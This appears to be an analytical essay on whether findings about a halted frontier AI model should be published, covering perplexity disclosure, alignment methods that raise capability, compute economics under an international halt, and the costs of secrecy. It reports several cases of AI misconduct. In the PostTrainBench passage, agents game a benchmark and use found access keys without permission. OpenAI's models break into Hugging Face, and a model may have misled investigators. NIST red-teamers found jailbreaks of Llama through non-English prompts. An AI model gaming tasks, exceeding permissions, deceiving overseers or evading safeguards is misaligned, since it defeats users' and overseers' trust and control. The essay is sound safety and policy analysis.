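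Most rivals lack OpenAI's test data and use different tokenizers, so they can't place their own models on its scale. A tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces makes each piece easier to predict, which lowers the score without making the model any better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total prediction error by the same number of tokens. If a rival's tokenizer produced 20% more tokens than OpenAI's from the same text, a log-perplexity of 0.70 would correspond to 0.84 on OpenAI's scale. But the rival would need the text to calculate this, and it is OpenAI's private code.

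People disagree about how much OpenAI gave up. thezvi thinks the disclosure did the company real harm. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, argues that the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them, and wants Anthropic to do the same. thezvi wants this too, but thinks securities rules may prevent Anthropic from publishing before mid-December because it recently listed its shares.

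### What the critics say about perplexity

Critics have mostly objected to using perplexity as a basis for limits, not to publishing it. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that perplexity is a poor guide to real-world risk because we can't tell from a model's skill at predicting text what an agent will do with access to an online service. He would rather test how models behave in isolated environments.

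Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a common kind of transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it gets wrong while still scoring a very low perplexity. Perplexity is based on an average across tokens, so one wrong token in a very long text hardly changes it, even if that token is the one that matters.

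OpenAI concedes that chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The same is true of a better harness. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same base model, so both scores correspond to the same log-perplexity.

It is also unclear how much the chart explains. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics as their perplexity fell, but points out that many things were improving at the same time. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

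Others find the measure useful despite these problems. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls it a natural measure to track and to build limits around. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, prefers limits based on it to limits on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

If the critics are right that perplexity is only loosely related to what a model can do, a rival learns less from it than Pachocki's table of abilities might suggest. Publishing a halted model's log-perplexity would probably be safer than describing how researchers got the model to do something dangerous.

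### Does sharing capability information lower risk?

Pachocki decided that openness would do more good than harm in one case. Christiano (2023) defends a similar view more generally in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the request of ARC Evals (later METR, and unrelated to ARC Prize). He wanted ARC Evals to publish its test tasks, results and observations of what models do well or badly, along with small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results.

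Christiano expects that a better understanding of what models can do would help mainly by reducing surprises. Developers who underestimate a model may guard it poorly or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also tend to respond to evidence of models' capabilities. He guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

The downside of publishing is faster AI progress, because impressive results attract investment and good evaluations give researchers ideas. He thinks this effect is fairly small because the people pushing AI forward fastest already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Useful methods also tend to emerge anyway. He notes that chain of thought appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

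He also argues that faster progress now means slower progress later, because researchers use up the easy improvements early. He guesses that if better agents sped up AI by one day now, they would slow it by half a day later. A day when AI is very powerful is worth perhaps twice as much for safety as a day now, so the later slowdown would roughly offset the speedup. His overall estimate, which he calls a "wild guess", is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harms.

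Christiano also believed that language-model agents were an unusually safe form of AI because people could follow the steps they took. This looks less convincing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The adapter that helped Astra so much also works by preserving reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. But his estimate doesn't depend on this belief, since he says it holds even without any special focus on agents.

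A bigger difficulty is that he was writing about existing models, many of which outsiders could use. The benefits of sharing could well be larger with a halted model, because nobody outside the developer could test it. Without sharing, governments would have to take the developer's word for how dangerous the model was, and other developers close to building something similar would get no warning.

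The harms could grow as well. Rival researchers, whom Christiano expected to learn least from publication, would learn from results on the halted model because they would know no more about it than anyone else. They also couldn't discover the elicitation methods independently, as people did with chain of thought, unless those methods also worked on weaker models. Christiano's trade of time now for time later works only if the later time is more valuable. A halt would presumably happen when AI was already very powerful, so a day lost then might be one of the valuable ones.

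His argument is therefore stronger for the existence of an ability than for the method used to elicit it. Governments and other developers need to know that a model can do something dangerous, and a reviewer can't hide this for long. They seldom need the exact prompts or agent design to act on that knowledge, although a developer testing its own model for the same danger might.

ARC Evals made a similar choice about what to publish in August 2023, when it described its tests on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and any detailed discussion of the models' strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually be considerably more open, and he may well have been right about models the public could already use. For a halted model, the more cautious approach seems a better starting point, but readers would then have to trust that the evaluators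 had chosen a fair harness.

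## Do alignment methods and reports of misbehaviour also raise capability?

Some alignment methods also raise capability. One of the best known made language models far more useful with very little extra computing. Reports of misbehaviour usually help rivals less, although a description of how a model cheats can help other developers train their own models.

Alignment and capability are hard to separate because a model isn't much use to people unless it does what they ask. An agent trained to delete only the files a user names is less likely to destroy someone's work, and it is also a better product.

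### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, predicted text well but often failed to do what users wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to correct this using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which earlier researchers had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. The work was part of a programme to align AI with human intentions.

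The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. The team then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

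Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have, at least on their customers' tasks.

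InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

RLHF may only have brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. The tuned models initially did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, and the team had to mix pretraining data back in to recover most of the loss. This fits the narrow gain that Davidson and colleagues measured. But a rival who wants a useful model cheaply won't much care whether RLHF added abilities or brought out existing ones. By that standard, the 2022 paper's finding was relevant to capability.

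Other developers adopted the method, and researchers simplified it. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several successors, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. These successors are still in use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to make a small model seek power less, and 95% of their proposals used training on preferences, mostly DPO.

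### Why a fix for reward hacking might help everyone

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. *PostTrainBench* gives an AI agent ten hours on one chip to improve a base model's score on a chosen test. *PostTrainBench* reports that some agents trained the model on the test questions or downloaded a model that someone else had already tuned. Others found access keys and used them to generate training data without permission.

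Suppose a developer used reinforcement learning to make agents better at this work and rewarded them for the final score. An agent that downloaded a finished model would get a high reward, so training would make it more likely to do so again. The agent would learn very little about improving models, and the developer would still have paid for the computing. If the cheating spread, the developer might have to drop the task or stop the run early.

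With a working fix, high rewards would again go to agents that had done the task, and the developer could train for longer on more tasks. The fix would be just as useful to someone training a model to write malware. This argument is based on how reinforcement learning works rather than on a measured gain in capability. The size of any gain would also depend on the fix. A reliable way to tell whether an agent did its task could improve almost any training of this kind, but blocking one download site does little to improve a model's mathematics.

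Reports of misbehaviour can help in a similar way even when they offer no fix. Anyone building a training environment can read the list of tricks in *PostTrainBench* and block each one in advance. But a report that a model lied to its users in 8% of conversations would give a rival almost nothing it could use.

### Do more capable models score better on safety tests?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores correlate with general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

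They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model:

capability score = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w₁₂·z₁₂

Each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test scores. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, got 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters got −7.56.

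Next, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better on safety.

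| Safety test | What the model should do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answer questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognise everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | give answers that a judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treat demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refuse harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
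| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | play text adventures without seeking power | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | avoid simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Many of these measure what a model knows or how good its answers are, while several of the tests with low or negative correlations measure how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues mention this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation. For example, on BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was 0.77 for questions with enough context to settle the answer but −0.37 for ambiguous ones.

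### What the correlations can't tell us

These figures compare different models, but someone deciding whether to publish a method needs to know how it affects a single model. The Brier score, which partly measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlates at 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. Ren and colleagues note that it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, so a method could improve a model's Brier score without making it more capable. Conversely, a low correlation doesn't rule out spillover, because a fix for reward hacking could improve the next training run even if hacking were unrelated to capability among today's models.

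A correlation also doesn't measure how much scores differ between models. If every model scored between 60 and 62 on a safety test, the ranking could follow capability perfectly, and a targeted fix could still raise the score far more than a bigger model would. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that a test lends itself to safetywashing when its scores both correlate with capability and rise steeply with it.

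Their conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" seems too strong for this evidence. The two tests they label "alignment" measure which answers people prefer, or which ones a model picks in their place. Neither measures whether a model deceives its developers or stays within its permissions, which researchers would probably most want to know about a halted model.

Later studies have checked parts of the result on newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores, so the first step of the method still seems sound. Safety seems harder to reduce to a single component. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety tests on 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models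 on 56 tests and found that tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. It also found that BBQ's accuracy score behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test, which fits the earlier result.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models turn to dangerous abilities and found almost no relation to general capability, with a correlation of about 0.10. But such figures can depend heavily on the choice of models and scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. Another measure, which also gives credit for spotting unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 across the same 20 models.

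These studies suggest that capability behaves roughly like a single quantity, while safety behaves like several. How much an alignment method raises capability therefore probably depends on which behaviour it changes, and the word "alignment" in a paper's title does little to help predict the increase.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues published their work on automated alignment researchers in August 2026. Each run targets one failure in a small public model. Four agents survey the literature, and then five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each proposes a method, writes a short paper about it, and trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scores the result, and the agents share their scores and code before trying again, for up to 48 hours in total.

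The ten failures are sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in data. The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.85, it closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five tests. The mean falls to zero if any one test fails to improve. A monitor rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

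Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat any of this as a direct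 comparison. They also toned down the paper's title, originally *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The study doesn't show whether the fixes made models more capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, which is a sensible way to avoid damaging a model, but a method that raised those scores would have passed. They also didn't test whether the fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their work on reward hacking doesn't show whether a fix would help such training.

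### Is the pipeline a general research tool?

Anthropic released the code so that others could align their own models. A user could presumably replace the deception tests with mathematics tests, rewrite the instructions and run much the same loop to build a more capable model.

It probably gave rivals little they didn't already have, though. *PostTrainBench*, whose code is also public, already has agents improve models on ordinary capability tests. In one case, an agent raised a small Google model's score on a test of using software tools to 89%, compared with 67% for the official tuned version. Two earlier alignment agents were also public: Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* and Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026).

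The model running the pipeline may also matter more than the pipeline. In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, changing only that model raised the improvement from almost nothing to 78 percentage points. The pipeline still has some effect. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

This changes if the halted model does the research itself. The methods it develops could work on other people's models, and a rival who read them would get some of the benefit of its research ability without access to the model. A rule against copying the model's answers wouldn't prevent this, because the value would be in the methods.

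Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic says this was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production alignment procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, readers can work out that the production procedure uses more than 30 million. Anthropic may not mind revealing this, but a reviewer could easily miss a similar disclosure in a paper about a halted model.

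A fix can also speed up AI development by removing a developer's reason to hold a model back. A fix that doesn't work could have the same effect if the developer believes it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when results are hard to check, automated research may contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe.

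### Which alignment outputs spill over most?

The ranking below is reasoned from these cases, not measured.

| Output | Likely spillover | Main reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of misbehaviour | Low | Readers learn of a fault but still have to find the cure | Details of the cause, or of tricks for cheating in training |
| Audit method | Low to moderate | Developers can use an automatic audit as a training target | Measuring how well a model does its task |
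| Training recipe | Moderate to high | Readers can apply it to their own models | Curing a fault that holds back many skills |
| Dataset or code | Moderate to high, often above the recipe alone | Readers can use it immediately | Including answers written by the halted model |

Audit methods rank above reports partly because of the Sonnet 5 experiment, in which Sonnet 5 tried to improve a score from Petri, a public tool that looks for misbehaviour by putting models through simulated conversations. A test that rewards honesty would mostly make models more honest, but one that also rewards finishing the job could make them more capable.

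Code usually ranks above a recipe because it includes the recipe and the settings a paper might leave out. Datasets vary more. Sonnet 5 built its 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data, so publishing them would reveal little about what Opus 4.8 can do. A halted model's own worked solutions would be far more useful to a rival as training data, even if the researchers collected them only to study the model's honesty.

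## Who could exploit a finding during a halt, and how much would it be worth to them?

A finding about a halted model would probably be worth most to a capable state or company that isn't obeying the halt. Developers who obey the halt couldn't use most findings until it ended, and small groups would often lack the hardware to use them. A finding that cut training compute by a fifth would be worth perhaps two months of ordinary progress in AI methods, though this estimate is rough and the value could be much higher during a long halt.

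Who could exploit a finding depends on what the halt covers. If it covered only the model that crossed the danger threshold, every other developer could use the finding immediately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader halt. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Countries would also ban research that advances frontier AI.

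### Developers who obey the halt

These developers have the skill and the chips to use nearly any finding. But under the draft rules, they couldn't use a new training method in a large run, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, so a leaked training method would be nearly useless to them for now.

The draft lets companies keep running existing models, so a developer who read about a new elicitation method, such as a better harness, could try it the same day, unless the research ban also covered that.

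A halt that capped compute but had no list of approved methods would make methods more valuable than they are now. Nobody could get ahead by using more compute, so using a rival's method would be one of the few ways left. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, but methods mattered much more below it, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The study relies mainly on one test of knowledge and reasoning, and its data end in March 2025, before much of the recent progress in post-training.

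### States and companies outside the halt

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement while some states with much less capability stay out. Those states could use a finding at any scale they could afford. Scher and colleagues guess that a halt by the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. A leaked method could help that developer catch up sooner.

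A finding would help most where chips are scarce. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as an example of methods making up for weaker hardware. It reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

Anyone using a method would still need a data centre, and according to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months. A method that reduced the number of chips needed by a fifth would do little for a country with hardly any, but a country just short of what it needed might be able to start training without building anything more.

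### Covert projects

A covert project also has to hide its chips, and each published method that saves compute makes the cluster it needs a little smaller and easier to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at recent rates of progress, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects state-backed covert projects to be very good at security and perhaps to have secret data centres. He also points out that researchers need a lot of compute to test ideas at scale, which makes them easier to detect. If a paper on a halted model showed that a method worked at frontier scale, a covert team could skip some of those tests.

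### Small groups with little hardware

Under the draft rules, a group could own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Running at half their top speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. A finding that cut the computation by 20% would reduce the four years to a little over three, which is still far too slow for building a frontier model from scratch.

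Small groups could do more with findings about post-training, because fine-tuning an existing open model takes little compute. Scher expects that if rogue academics make any progress, it will be slow or come from an entirely new approach to AI.

Small developers may depend more than others on published research. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that they eventually catch up with the frontier as long as the field shares at least some progress. If researchers published little else about AI methods during a halt, papers on halted models could make up much of that shared progress.

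### How much compute does a new idea take?

Any of these groups might develop a finding further, which takes experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such work has needed. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For the paper that introduced each one, he added up the operations used to train every model and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on a single machine with eight chips.

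Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Testing them could still take many chips. One way of spreading training across chips needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with at most 8 H100s. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

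The hardware figure is weaker than it sounds. Barnett's list gives hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the eight from 2024. All eight took more than 10²¹ operations, roughly the GPT-2 limit, and seven took over 60 times that. Barnett finds that the operations needed have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and projects that the typical innovation will take around 1,000 H100s by 2028. His totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, people working under a cap would have more reason to save compute than these researchers did.

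Even so, every innovation on the list took fewer than 10²⁴ operations. The draft agreement's cap on training runs would not have stopped any of them by itself, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research.

### Ideas that need testing at scale

Someone can invent a method using little compute without knowing whether it will matter in a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. A team that tested only tiny networks would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage in larger ones.

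Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the size of models in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to transformers. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data added another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for. The other improvements they tested in their own experiments together gave less than a tenfold gain.

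The largest transformers in the study had only about 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation, and the study leaves out post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large models because compute was growing. Under a compute cap, they might look for methods that work well in small models.

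Barnett's results are compatible with these. Eight chips may be enough to invent a hundred methods but not to find out which of them will matter at the frontier. If a paper showed that a halted model relied heavily on a certain mechanism, readers would know that the mechanism still works at scale. A small or covert team could hardly learn this any other way, and the confirmation might be worth more to it than the description of the method.

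### A worked estimate

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a published finding lets developers train an equally good model with 20% less compute. They need 0.8 times as much as before, so the compute-equivalent gain, *g*, is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If methods normally improve by a factor of *r* each year, they improve by r^(t/12) in *t* months. Setting this equal to *g* gives the number of months of normal progress that the finding is worth:

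t = 12 × ln(g) / ln(r)

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated *r* from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which makes *r* roughly 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimated *r* at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. The range is wide largely because the estimate of how much extra compute improves capability relied on only three families of models.

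| Assumption | Yearly improvement, *r* | Value of a 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), central estimate | about 3 | 2.4 months |
| The same study, 95% range | 1.8 to 5.3 | 4.5 to 1.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), central estimate | about 6 | 1.5 months |
| The same study, full range | 1 to 50 | no upper limit to 0.7 months |
| Progress at a tenth of the 2024 study's rate | 1.12 | 24 months |

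There is no upper limit at *r* = 1 because methods would not be improving, so normal progress would never match the finding.

The last row matters most for a halt. Scher guesses that if frontier AI research became a crime, research effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former rate, the same finding would be worth two years instead of 2.4 months. It would save the same amount of compute, but anyone without it would need far longer to make up the difference.

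If there were a fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations, a developer could use the finding to train a model under the cap that would previously have taken 1.25 × 10²⁴. Regulators would have to lower the cap to 8 × 10²³ to keep it as strict as before.

One such finding would hardly matter, but ten would make the cap about nine times as loose if their gains multiplied. The combined gain would probably be smaller than that. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. A gain measured on a halted model might also be smaller in models under the cap, if it depends on scale.

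Large findings are a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. Under the formula, a cut of that size is worth almost 22 months at *r* = 3.

### The day the halt ends

If everyone obeyed a universal halt, nobody would use a published finding to train a stronger model while the halt lasted. That lowers the immediate harm, but people could still use the finding afterwards, along with every other idea that appeared in the meantime.

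Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, with a possible extension of two. If methods kept improving threefold a year on paper, a training run after a five-year halt could use the accumulated ideas to match the results of a run 243 (3⁵) times as large before it. If methods improved a tenth as fast, the factor would be only 1.7. The true figure would depend on how well the research ban worked and how many of the ideas failed when tried at scale.

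Regulators might get little warning of the jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough compute to use them. Models under the cap would then show no sign of what the better algorithms could do, and the improvement would arrive all at once when the cap rose.

Developers could make the jump larger by preparing to expand before an agreement ends, and Finke warns that they could do this if they were confident that it would expire on a fixed date. He envisions raising the cap in steps, which would let regulators see the effect of each step before allowing the next. Regulators would have to count the unused ideas as well as the compute. If those ideas were worth a factor of 10, raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ and allowing the new methods at the same time would have the effect of a hundredfold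 increase in compute.

Safety research would accumulate too, and one of the main reasons for a halt is to allow time for it. Ending the halt would be safer only if that research had kept up with the unused ideas.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate ignores the chance that someone else would have made the same discovery. If a covert project would have found the method a month later anyway, publication gives it a head start of only one month. Independent discovery would be less likely during a halt, though, because fewer people would be working on frontier methods.

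The 2.4-month estimate also assumes that someone acts on the finding. If there is an even chance that a covert project would use it, and an even chance that the project would otherwise have missed it, the expected value falls to 0.6 months. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they would vary by finding. A state already running a covert project would presumably read everything published about halted models, and one such reader is enough to cause harm.

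Finally, the estimate counts only the harm. The same finding might show other developers how to remove a dangerous flaw from their own models. It might also help end the halt safely, since progress in safety research is one of the conditions Finke considers for relaxing an agreement. There is no accepted way to convert these benefits into months of capability progress. A finding that would advance a covert project by 2.4 months might still be worth publishing if several developers were about to train models with the same flaw.

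## What is lost when findings about a halted model are kept secret?

When findings about a halted model stay secret, outside researchers can't catch mistakes in them or build on them, and the public can't check the evidence for lifting or extending the halt. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a reviewer blocked a paper because it was dangerous or because it embarrassed someone. Outside reviewers with access to the secret material can make up for part of this loss, but they currently depend on developers to grant it.

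### Mistakes that outsiders could catch

Even careful, independent researchers can easily make mistakes when studying a frontier model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. They describe their difficulties in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

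On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used a shared message board. The extra data led them to revise the report significantly. For instance, they had mistaken "PHASEONE", which was part of an agent's name, for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

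Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. Sol once omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR expects there are other errors it hasn't caught, and can't rule out that Sol misled it on purpose.

Another team could look for such errors by giving the same transcripts to a different company's model, but readers of the public report can't do this. The investigators quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed only 30 raw excerpts in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

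Publication alone wouldn't always allow a full replication, because outsiders would also need to run the model. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A halted model would also be unavailable, except to people with a research exemption.

Outsiders can check a good deal without access to the model. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, critics soon questioned whether the shape of the curve was real. Outsiders can also test a method on other models. Suppose a team reports that a halted model lies less after a new kind of training. University researchers could try the same training on open models, and might find that it only teaches them to lie more subtly. They might also find a way to improve it. If the result stayed secret, the original team could keep believing that the training worked,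 and a government could lift the halt because of it.

### Who can judge whether a halt should end?

Scher and co-authors propose waiting for an established consensus that alignment methods for superintelligent AI work. Finke suggests that governments could appoint a council of experts to judge whether the risk has fallen far enough. But scientists can hardly reach a consensus about methods they aren't allowed to read about. Agreement among the few people with access would be much weaker evidence that the methods work, especially if most of those people worked for the developer.

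Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition the agreement sets, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose. Other people might try to prolong the halt after it was safe to end it. Secrecy would make both easier. A company could show the council only its best results, and an official who wanted the halt to continue could withhold evidence of a successful fix.

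Finke also points out that even if the condition is clear, it may be hard to produce evidence that every country in the agreement trusts. If the United States announced that secret tests had shown an American model to be safe, China would have little reason to believe it.

The public would have even less information if a company halted a model under its own safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of that December. Eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve describe some form of oversight. But the companies can revise these policies, and each would decide for itself when to resume unless an outside body had the power to do so.

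### The unpublished NIST study

In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red teaming AI systems, which means trying to get them to misbehave. The exercise was part of a programme that NIST, the US government's standards institute, ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The systems included Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars.

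The researchers found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also found that some risk categories in NIST's own framework were too vague to use.

Their report never came out. According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED article, several people told the magazine that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department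 of Commerce, declined to comment.

In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the team wrote the report and that nobody published it. The reason is less well established. The post hints at a political motive by noting that this was in January 2025, but offers no direct evidence.

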